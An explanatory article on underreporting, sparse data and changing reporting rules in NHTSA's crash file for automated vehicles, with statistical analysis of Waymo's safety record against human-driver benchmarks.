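# Underreporting and Sparse Data in Crash Databases for Highly Automated Vehicles

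## What are these crash databases, and what does underreporting mean in them?

Highly automated vehicles are vehicles whose software does all of the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Most of what the public knows about their crashes in the United States comes from official databases, mainly a file of company reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, collects and publishes. The file contains many minor crashes but few serious ones. Some crashes are missing from it, and many of its reports lack facts that researchers need.

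The reports for July 2021 to December 2024 contain far fewer usable crashes than records. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US auto insurers, started with 1,692 records. Many were updates, or second reports of the same crash by another company, and merging them left 977 incidents. The study then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened with a human driving, or were hardly crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on the car. It also excluded two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge. Of the remaining 736 crashes, 641 injured nobody, six caused a serious injury and none caused a death.

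The file has since grown. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 3,773 filings on crashes up to August 2026, which reduced to 2,668 distinct incidents on public roads. Severe outcomes are still rare, however. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, drew 1,477 crashes from the reports up to June 2025, and 32 of them involved a moderate, serious or fatal injury. They had to pool those three grades because they contained so few records.

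### Levels of automation, and why robotaxis fill the file

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) adopts its definitions. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, but not both at once. At Level 2 it handles both, but the human driver must stay fully engaged; millions of privately owned cars have this kind of driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, and NHTSA calls it an automated driving system, or ADS. At Level 3 a human must still be ready to take the wheel back when the system signals. A Level 4 system needs no such human as long as it stays inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions it is designed for. A Level 5 system would have no such limits,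 but nobody has deployed one.

In practice, nearly every "ADS crash" involves a Level 4 car, usually a robotaxi. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted 1,493 crashes for NHTSA and found that 1,437 involved light vehicles, 37 heavy vehicles, 15 shuttles and four Level 3 prototypes. Three robotaxi companies account for most of the 736 crashes in the IIHS study: Waymo with 488, Cruise (then part of General Motors) with 141 and Zoox with 53.

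One reason is mileage. Waymo's cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020, and 20.9 million in 2024. Another is that a fleet operator generally knows what happens to its cars, whereas the maker of a privately owned car may never hear of a crash. NHTSA also sets a lower reporting threshold for an ADS than for Level 2 driver assistance, so companies must report ADS crashes that involve less damage or injury.

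The kind of driving behind the reports has changed too. By Espeland's count, the share of light-vehicle crashes involving a car with no safety driver rose from 14% in 2022 to 84% in 2024. Pooling the years therefore mixes early reports, mostly about test cars with an employee at the wheel, with later ones, mostly about cars with no human driver (though possibly with passengers).

### Who writes the records

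The federal crash file comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, which requires the companies it names to report certain crashes involving an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. The order currently names 106 companies. Each fills in a form with fixed fields, such as road type, speed and highest injury alleged, and a free-text crash narrative. NHTSA adds five fields for identifiers and dates and removes personal and confidential business information, but otherwise publishes what the companies submit, as its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. The operator's narrative is therefore often the only detailed public account of a robotaxi crash.

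California has an older set of company reports. Since 2014 the state has required firms that test Level 4 vehicles on its public roads to submit form OL316 for any crash that causes an injury or any amount of property damage. The state uses these reports to oversee testing, and they include minor contacts that two human drivers would not report.

Police officers write the crash records for human-driven vehicles. Each state keeps its own database of police-reported crashes, with its own rules. The damage threshold is $1,000 in California and Texas, but was $300 in Arizona during the IIHS study. State databases usually exclude crashes on private property. NHTSA uses such records to build two national databases for studying road safety. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is a census of fatal crashes, and the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) is a nationally representative sample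 of police-reported crashes of every severity.

Neither FARS nor CRSS fits robotaxis well. FARS covers only deaths, and the IIHS team found no Level 4 deaths to compare with them. CRSS data cannot be broken down by state or city, while robotaxis operate in a handful of cities, so Teoh and colleagues had to use the state databases of Arizona, California and Texas instead. CRSS data are also released late. When Jang used them, they ran only through 2024, so 1,622 of the 2,450 ADS incidents in that analysis fell outside the period with human data for comparison.

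The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal board that picks individual accidents, works out why they happened and issues recommendations. It cannot enforce them, whereas NHTSA can open a defect investigation and see a recall through. The NTSB investigated the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and in 2026 it opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Its reports are much more detailed than a company's form, but they cover only chosen cases and yield no statistics. The Uber crash is not in the federal file because it predates the Standing General Order.

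### Five gaps that are easy to confuse

Underreporting is only one of five problems that can make a crash database look sparse, although people use the word loosely for all of them. The other four have different causes and need different remedies.

Some types of crashes are rare in the data because they are rare on the road. This is data sparsity, and complete reporting by the companies would not fix it. For example, six of the 736 crashes in the IIHS study were head-on collisions. The data may well include every head-on collision from those years, but six are too few to estimate a reliable rate or to train a model to recognize such crashes.

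Other crashes are absent because the rules don't require companies to report them. A company that follows the rules is not underreporting, even if one thinks the rules are poor. For example, since June 2025 a robotaxi's operator has not had to report a crash in which a delivery van backs into the stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, with nobody hurt and neither vehicle towed. The operator would still have to report the crash if the robotaxi had backed into the van. Before June 2025 it had to report both, so a drop in the count after that date does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. The rules for Level 2 cars dropped a more serious category at the same time. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* points out that a tow-away on its own no longer triggers a report for these cars.

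Underreporting in the strict sense means that a crash happened and fell within the database's scope but is missing from it. For example, a private car with Level 2 driver assistance switched on and no data link to its maker hits a wall, the air bag opens, and the owner tells only the insurer. The crash meets the criteria of the Standing General Order, but a company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it. The manufacturer doesn't know about this one, so it goes unrecorded even though no one broke the rules. Police data on human drivers miss far more crashes. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that over half of US crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to police. Underreporting therefore affects both sides of a comparison between robotaxis and human drivers, and probably affects the human side much more.

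A report can also omit important information, such as injury severity. In the first ten months of the order, NHTSA received reports of 392 crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance, but its *Summary Report* (2022) could give an injury severity for only 98 of them, because a company that relied on the car's own data link might know that an air bag had opened but not whether anyone was hurt. ADS reports omit severity less often, but still often enough to matter. The IIHS study lists six crashes with a known serious injury and 20 with an injury severity that was unknown but not fatal. Serious crashes are so rare in these data that if a third of those 20 were serious, the total would roughly double.

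The last gap is missing data on exposure, the amount of driving in which crashes could have occurred, usually measured in vehicle miles travelled. A crash rate is a crash count divided by exposure. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 488 crashes, about nine times Zoox's 53. Waymo's cars might be worse, or they might only have driven much further. Readers can't tell which from the federal file, because the order does not require companies to report their mileage or even the size of their fleets. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so its crash rate can be calculated, but other operators release very limited figures or none. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 64 driverless crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles.

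Even then, not all miles are comparable. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so the IIHS team excluded freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. The number of injuries also depends on how many people are in the vehicles. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types between ADS and human-driven vehicles. This comparison requires no mileage data and includes every operator, but it cannot show which group crashes more often.

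### A file built to find defects

The lack of mileage makes sense given that NHTSA wanted the reports to help it check that manufacturers comply with US law on safety defects. That law requires manufacturers to keep their vehicles and equipment free of defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and to recall them if such a defect is found. An ADS counts as motor vehicle equipment under the law, but before 2021 NHTSA had poor means of checking compliance for automation.

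NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency's case for renewing the programme, describes how little information the agency used to receive. The existing "early warning" rules required some manufacturers to report deaths and injuries, but only once a quarter, and only when a third party had alleged a defect. The reports did not show whether a vehicle had an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance, and companies that only operated ADS vehicles did not have to report at all. The evidence might have gone by the time NHTSA learned of a useful case.

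The Standing General Order fixes those faults. It requires a report if the automation was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash, whether or not anyone blames the vehicle, and it requires reports of the more serious crashes within days. When NHTSA announced the order in 2021, it said that it would use the reports to look for common patterns and to choose crashes for follow-up, which could mean sending a special investigation team to a single crash. Even one well-chosen case is very useful for this work. An investigator who reads three reports of cars failing in the same way can ask the company for its data without knowing how many miles the fleet drove.

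A statistician would have made nearly the opposite choices. Companies must file quickly, before they have verified the facts, and they have no obligation to look for missing information. The order also covers minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged 577 of their 736 crashes (78%) too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. One crash can have several rows because of updates and overlapping reports, although the 2025 version of the order reduces the overlap. NHTSA warns that the data "should not be assumed to be statistically representative of all crashes".

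NHTSA says in its description of the order that the reports can also help evaluate how safe these vehicles are, so safety research is not a misuse of the file. Researchers also have few other sources. In an April letter to the agency, IIHS (2026) called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. To calculate a crash rate from the file, researchers have to supply the mileage and a way to separate real crashes from trivial contacts, because the file was designed without either. In the same letter, IIHS asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage by location and make the file more like FARS and CRSS. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form, so new reports still will not include mileage. It expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, more than the whole file held by that August.

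## Why do driverless vehicles yield so few serious crashes to study?

Very few of the thousands of ADS crash reports that NHTSA expects each year will describe a serious injury. The main reason is that serious crashes are rare per mile for any driver, and driverless fleets have not yet driven many miles. Robotaxis also keep mostly to slow streets and often travel with nobody inside. They may drive better than people too, which would explain part of the shortage of data.

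### Rare crashes, few miles

The IIHS data on human drivers provide a base rate for fatal crashes. In the parts of Arizona, California and Texas where Waymo ran driverless cars, Teoh and colleagues counted about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements of human drivers on roads other than freeways, and 4,895 of these, or roughly one in 184, were in fatal crashes. (An involvement is one vehicle in one crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice.) The same drivers covered about 222 billion miles, or 45 million for each fatal involvement. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, so a typical person would average one fatal crash in about 50 lifetimes.

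Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. That was up from just over 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet drove about as far in one quarter as it did in the whole period of the IIHS study. The total is still tiny by national standards, since Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or about 271 million miles every 45 minutes.

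No other operator offers a comparable record. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of China's Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. But the Chinese government does not release crash data. Zoox, Tesla and May Mobility run much smaller services in the United States and disclose less about them.

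At the human rate, vehicles driving 271.3 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes, so the low base rate and limited mileage largely explain the scarcity of deaths. Those factors can't account for how few serious injuries there are. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on similar streets is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, or about 58 over this distance, but its published percentages imply that it had three.

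### Slow streets, empty cars and better driving

Injury risk depends heavily on how much a vehicle's velocity changes in the collision (delta-V). Waymo estimates that both vehicles' velocities changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of the crashes it reported to NHTSA, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. In the IIHS sample, the Level 4 car was stationary just before 429 of the 736 crashes and traveling at 45 mph or more before only 11. Such data contain many harmless collisions and few serious ones, which also creates the class imbalance that makes injury prediction difficult.

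Driverless vehicles yield few serious crashes partly because of the streets they drive on. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Even excluding freeways, none happened where the limit was above 45 mph, compared with about 20% for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates from these shares because they had no mileage broken down by speed limit. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported in November that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Data from faster roads will now accumulate more slowly.

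Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026. In the IIHS data, 25 of the 31 reportable crashes of empty Waymo cars damaged only property (81%), compared with 18 of the 33 crashes of occupied ones (55%). If the empty cars had had the same mix of outcomes as the occupied ones, about 14 of their crashes rather than six would have involved an injury or an unknown outcome. That would raise the total from 21 to about 29, or roughly 0.6 per million miles, compared with 1.7 for human drivers in the same two categories. Empty cars therefore explain some of the gap but not most of it.

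In its defence, Waymo also points out that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that deploy an air bag in any vehicle are 82% below the human benchmark, the same reduction as for crashes with an injury, and the absence of passengers cannot explain the drop in air-bag deployments.

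The pattern by crash type also suggests that driving behaviour matters. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 72 single-vehicle injury crashes, while Waymo had 15 and two. The gap is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, at 169 for human drivers and 88 for Waymo. Waymo's advantage is therefore largest where a driver's own mistakes matter most and smallest in a type where the other driver often does the hitting, whereas slower streets alone would presumably make crashes of every type milder. A writer for Understanding AI read the reports on 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved an injury or a deployed air bag, and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. Waymo wrote those reports, so they are not neutral evidence on fault, but which car hit the other from behind is hard to misdescribe.

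### What a count of zero can show

Crash counts vary by chance, and statisticians usually judge by how much with the Poisson distribution. It describes events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile and a fleet drives n miles, the expected number of crashes is μ = λn, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

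For zero crashes, the formula reduces to e^(−μ). If three crashes are expected, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. This gives the rule of three: after n miles with no crashes, the 95% upper bound on the true crash rate is about 3/n per mile.

By the end of 2024, Waymo had recorded about 50 million driverless miles and no fatal crash. At the human rate of 4,895 fatal involvements per 222 billion miles, a fleet would expect about 1.1 in that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would therefore have had none with probability e^(−1.1), or about one third. The rule of three puts the upper bound on Waymo's rate at 3 per 50 million miles, about 2.7 times the human rate, so the record is compatible with any rate from zero to well above that of human drivers.

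By June 2026, driverless cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a car crashed into several vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, in what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The Waymo's speed was 0 mph, according to the federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as it was pulling into a parking lot in Tempe, near Phoenix. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital, according to Understanding AI. It is hard to blame the Waymo for either death, but both crashes count as fatal involvements because crashes involving human drivers are counted the same way in police data.

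Over 271.3 million miles, a fleet with the human rate would average about 6.0 fatal involvements, and Waymo had at least these two. At the human rate, the probability of two or fewer is about 6%. With two events, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3, so the upper bound is about 1.05 times the human rate. The best single estimate is a third of the human rate, but the data do not quite rule out a rate equal to the human one. The result is sensitive to a single crash, since the probability of a count that low would have been about 2% with one fatal involvement and 15% with three.

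A third happened on the night of 7 August 2026. *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) reports that an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo. *Man dies after being hit by car* (CBS News, 2026) places the Waymo in the opposite lane. The sum above excludes this crash because Waymo's published mileage stops in June and does not list Dallas, but any later sum will have to include it.

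The human rate in this calculation is also approximate, because it averages whole urban areas, and risk varies widely within and between them. Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If the streets Waymo uses were half as deadly per mile as the average, a fleet as safe as human drivers would be expected to have only three fatal involvements, and a count of two would be almost no evidence that Waymo is safer.

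### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety by road mileage alone. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

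To estimate the death rate of driverless cars to within 20%, a fleet would have to record nearly 100 deaths. If deaths occurred at the same rate as with human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for a fleet of 100 cars. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving before putting them into use.

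Waymo had driven almost exactly 275 million miles by mid-2026, but that distance alone does not pass Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires driving it without a death. Their benchmark is deaths per mile across the whole country, whereas the IIHS benchmark is vehicles in fatal crashes per mile on city streets. The IIHS rate is about twice as high, at 2.2 per 100 million miles. The IIHS measure suits a robotaxi fleet better because the fleet's own record also counts its vehicles in crashes.

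A fleet with no fatal involvements would need about 136 million miles to bring the upper bound on its rate down to this higher human rate. It would need 215 million miles with one, 286 million with two and about 350 million with three. Waymo said earlier in 2026 that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 286 million in late July. The Dallas crash about two weeks later, if counted, raised the requirement to about 350 million.

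At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would take about 40 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. But Kalra and Paddock were asking about a 20% improvement. Large differences take far fewer miles to detect, and common outcomes take fewer than rare ones, so current mileage already supports more conclusions than their headline figures might suggest. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions, except in the last row, which uses the IIHS human rate and the two deaths described above. The bounds treat the human rates as exact.

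| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's count | 95% upper bound, as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 0.20 |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 0.22 |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Fatal | about 6 | at least 2 | 1.05 |

Chance cannot explain the first three rows, although an unfair benchmark might partly explain them. The count of serious crashes could be slightly low, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify them and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Even with three more such crashes, the upper bound would be only about 20% of the human rate. The three recorded crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 1% to 15% of the human rate.

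Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical test of deaths, and it does not publish a separate fatality comparison. More data on human drivers would not help, because the limit comes from Waymo's smaller fleet. When Waymo tried its air-bag comparison with human benchmarks of different sizes, the uncertainty barely changed once the benchmark exceeded 100 million miles.

### What happens when researchers split the data

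Each of these totals combines several cities, so there is much less data for any single city. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury or worse over 8.6 million miles, which its page shows as a 100% reduction. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and the chance of their having none would have been about 15%. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate in Atlanta could be 1.6 times the human rate.

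A small sample can also make driverless vehicles look worse than they are. In the IIHS study, Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, by 3%, but that figure came from two crashes. After 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark. The two studies measure slightly different things, but the difference in sample size probably explains most of the change.

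Much the same happened with cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found three reportable Waymo crashes with a cyclist, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo could therefore be much safer than human drivers around cyclists, or much more dangerous. In the longer record, Waymo had nine crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark. Nine crashes are enough for an overall comparison, but not for one by city or between day and night. For some crash types, the comparison remains unclear even in the full record. Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an air-bag deployment against 13 expected, which is not a statistically significant difference.

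Smaller operators have had hardly any serious crashes. Over the months in which Waymo had its 78 crashes, Understanding AI found five injury crashes for Zoox, two for May Mobility and none for Tesla, even after including cars with a safety driver. Researchers could pool the companies' crashes to get a larger sample, but it would not represent any real fleet. Cruise, for example, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data, 32 of them in San Francisco. It stopped driverless operation in October 2023, so its record will not grow, and its crashes are weak evidence of how a Waymo or a Zoox drives today.

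### Do old miles still count?

Waymo's software has also changed. Platform Aeronaut reproduces the federal report on the Tempe crash, which lists the system as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10", and a May 2026 report, which lists Version 11. The 271.3 million miles include every release since driverless operation began, but the Poisson calculation assumes a constant rate.

Some changes correct a known fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a Waymo recall over flooded roads. On faster roads, the cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane they could not safely cross. All the affected cars had received an interim remedy by the time Waymo filed the report. The safety record from miles driven before the remedy therefore applies to cars that handled floods differently from those now on the road.

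Shared software can also break the assumption that crashes are independent. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis suddenly stopped across Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Years of uneventful driving are little help in predicting a failure that affects a whole fleet at once.

Waymo defends pooling data across software releases because recent driving makes up most of the total and smaller portions would have less statistical power. It also notes that researchers routinely group different versions of a safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking from several carmakers. These arguments are reasonable for assessing how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but less convincing for deciding whether to trust a release from last week.

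The strictest alternative is to restart the count of miles and crashes after each software update. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week with no serious-injury crashes would need less than four weeks to bring the upper bound on its serious-injury crash rate below the human benchmark. For fatal crashes, it would need about 34 weeks without one, and another update might well arrive before then.

Even starting the count afresh with new software would show only whether that software was worse than a human driver. Comparing it with the old software would be harder because the old software had so few serious crashes. At Waymo's pooled rate, driving 4 million miles a week would result in about 2.3 crashes a year with a serious injury or worse. If an update doubled the risk, the expected number would rise to 4.6, but a year's count could easily fail to reveal the change. Counting injury crashes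 of any severity would give a much earlier warning, since a doubling would raise the expected number in four weeks from about 11 to about 21. But an update could make severe crashes more likely without affecting minor ones.

One compromise is to keep the miles driven on older software but give them less weight, with the reduction depending on what changed. A new routine for dropping off passengers should not affect the evidence on how the vehicle handles red lights, but a new system for predicting what other drivers will do might affect nearly all the evidence. The crash file gives at most a software version number, so outsiders have no good way to choose the weights.

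## Which crashes must companies report to federal and state authorities?

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a company must report a crash only if the crash meets all of the order's criteria. NHTSA has amended the order three times since June 2021, so a collision that required a report within one day in 2023 may not require one now. California's own rules cover some crashes that the federal order leaves out.

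### The federal tests

The order binds only the companies it names, so other companies and private owners have no duty to report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) gives the number of named companies as 106, down from 114 under the previous version. They include carmakers such as Ford and Ferrari, developers of robotaxis and self-driving trucks, shuttle operators, and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. Apple was on the 2021 and 2023 lists but is not on the current one. Cruise is also no longer listed, although General Motors still is.

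A manufacturer must report crashes of vehicles it built, a supplier must report crashes of vehicles that carry its hardware or software, and an operator must report crashes of the ADS vehicles it runs. Under the order, a Level 2 car has no "operator", so when a private car crashes with Level 2 driver assistance switched on, the makers of the car and the system must report it, not the driver.

The event must also be a crash on a publicly accessible US road. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle does not have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes sharply and the car behind swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi counts as involved in the crash as long as someone alleges that its braking contributed. NHTSA argued in *Agency Information Collection Activities*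 (2026), its reply to public comments on the order, that this broad, objective definition leaves companies few judgment calls.

Companies must report a crash only if the automation was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. They can't leave out a crash just because a human grabbed the wheel, or the system gave up control, two seconds before the car hit something. The 2023 and 2025 versions also count an attempt to switch the system on, even if the car rejected it. According to NHTSA, the 30 seconds allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is driving.

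The harm done then determines the deadline. A company has five calendar days, weekends included, to report a crash in which

- someone died,
- someone went to hospital for treatment,
- an air bag deployed in any of the vehicles,
- any of the vehicles struck a "vulnerable road user", or
- a tow truck took away any of the vehicles, if the company's own vehicle had an ADS.

A vulnerable road user is anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so motorcyclists count along with pedestrians and cyclists. It makes no difference whether the injured person was in the automated car or in another one.

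Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly, by the 15th of the following month. A company must report such a crash if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. If it expects less, it must report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object. Companies do not file monthly reports for Level 2 cars.

Because the monthly test depends on property damage, companies do not have to report some crashes that cause minor injuries. For example, if a car bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, and the robotaxi's passenger has a sore neck but does not go to hospital, nobody has to report the crash. NHTSA seems to describe the rule more broadly, since it wrote in 2026 that companies must still report crashes of stationary vehicles "when there is an injury", but the text of the order requires a trip to hospital.

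The reporting period begins when the company has notice of the crash. A customer's phone call, a newspaper article or a lawsuit counts as notice, and the company cannot wait until it has checked the facts. Similarly, the period for reporting a serious crash begins when the company has notice of the harm that makes it serious. If a robotaxi firm logs a scrape for its monthly report and learns two weeks later that a passenger went to hospital, it then has five days to report the crash as serious. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

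### What changed between 2021 and 2025

NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) in June 2021 and replaced it about six weeks later with the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect on May 15, 2023, and the third amendment on June 16, 2025. The 2021 column below gives the original June text.

| | June 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
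|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day, with an update on day 10, even without contact | 1 day, with an update on day 10, even without contact | 5 days, only if a vehicle struck the person |
| Air bag deployment, with none of the above | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
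| Tow-away only, ADS | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, Level 2 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | No report |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly, for any damage | Monthly, for any damage | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000 or the ADS vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
| Other Level 2 crashes | No report | No report | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one crash | Each reports | Each reports | One report is enough, unless another company has materially different information |
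| Later updates | Any important new fact | Any important new fact | Nine listed fields, for five-day reports only |
| A month with no crashes | Report saying so | Report saying so | No report |

The 2023 amendment mostly moved deadlines and hardly affected which crashes companies had to report. The 2025 amendment changed the scope as well.

NHTSA dropped the one-day report for practical reasons. Companies had complained that it forced them to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, and that rushing made errors more likely. The agency often did not follow up for several days anyway, and in its experience most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. The duplicate reports did little to help investigators, who sometimes mistook a second report for a new crash. NHTSA now estimates the total paperwork at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the old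 rules.

NHTSA set the $1,000 threshold to filter out crashes in which another driver hits a stationary ADS vehicle. After reading thousands of reports, the agency had concluded that "fender benders" were less likely to lead to anything it could act on. That is a sensible priority for an agency looking for defects, but NHTSA acknowledges that an automated car can contribute to a crash while stationary, for instance by stopping where nobody expects it to. Such a pattern would show up first in minor rear-end collisions, many of which companies no longer have to report.

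Companies still have heavier reporting duties for ADS vehicles than for Level 2 cars because no human shares the driving. NHTSA refused one commenter's request to drop Level 2 from the order, saying that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. The agency expects about 3,704 initial Level 2 reports a year, all on the five-day track. For ADS vehicles it expects 2,810 five-day reports and 2,615 monthly ones, so even with the threshold, nearly half of new ADS reports would concern crashes with none of the serious outcomes.

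### Three invented crashes

Manufacturers no longer have to report a crash in which a private car with Level 2 driver assistance engaged drifts into a freeway guardrail and is towed away, if no air bag opens and nobody needs a hospital. This is true however expensive the repair is. Under the original order, they had to report such a crash within a day of learning about it and submit an update on the tenth day. From May 2023, they had five days to report it.

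In the second crash, a cyclist veers in front of a robotaxi. The robotaxi brakes without touching the cyclist, and the car behind runs into it, causing $900 of damage but no injuries. The 2021 and 2023 versions of the order put this crash in the most urgent category, which required a report within one day, because that category covered any crash in which a vulnerable road user had allegedly influenced the driving. The current order requires no report, because no vehicle struck anyone outside a car, the damage is below $1,000, and the robotaxi did not hit the other car. If the damage were $1,500, the operator would have to file a monthly report.

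In the last example, a robotaxi clips the mirror of a parked car and does $300 of damage. One company runs the robotaxi, another built it and a third developed the ADS, and each learns of the crash from its own sources. A month later, the operator learns from a lawyer's letter that a passenger went to hospital afterwards. Under the 2023 rules, the three companies could each have submitted a monthly report, and the operator could then have submitted an urgent report and a ten-day update, making five rows in the data for one crash. Under the current rules, one company submits a monthly report, because the robotaxi struck another vehicle, and the operator submits a five-day report when the letter arrives.

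### The break in June 2025

Monthly counts of ADS crash reports therefore measure different things before and after June 16, 2025. The break is easy to overlook because fleets were growing quickly at the time, so the total may not visibly drop.

The new threshold changes the mix of reported crashes as well as their number. In the IIHS study, the Level 4 car was stationary just before the crash in most cases, and 95 of the 736 crashes (13%) involved an injury or an unknown outcome. If 300 of the no-injury crashes had fallen below the new threshold, the same 95 would make up 22% of the file, and a careless reader might conclude that robotaxi crashes had become more severe. Crashes in which the ADS vehicle hit something would also make up a larger share, because the threshold exempts mainly those in which it was struck. Training a model on the older reports and testing it on the newer ones would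 mean testing it on a different population of crashes, even if nothing had changed on the road.

Researchers can avoid much of the inconsistency caused by changes to the reporting rule by using only the outcomes that have required a report in every version. For ADS vehicles, these are deaths, hospital treatment, air-bag deployments and tow-aways. The list for Level 2 cars is the same but without tow-aways. The reporting deadlines for these crashes have changed, but the definitions have not, and merging duplicate reports removes most of the remaining difference. However, this approach leaves a much smaller sample, and the database already contains few serious crashes. Applying the new rule to the old minor crashes is harder, because researchers would have to guess whether a company in 2023 would have expected the damage to exceed $1,000.

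### Where the order stands in December 2026

NHTSA kept the order in 2025 despite speculation early that year, recalled in Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), that the new administration would repeal it. The third amendment, dated April 24, 2025, restarted the order's three-year term, so its duties run until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* gives an expiry date of April 2026, but that was the end of the 2023 version.

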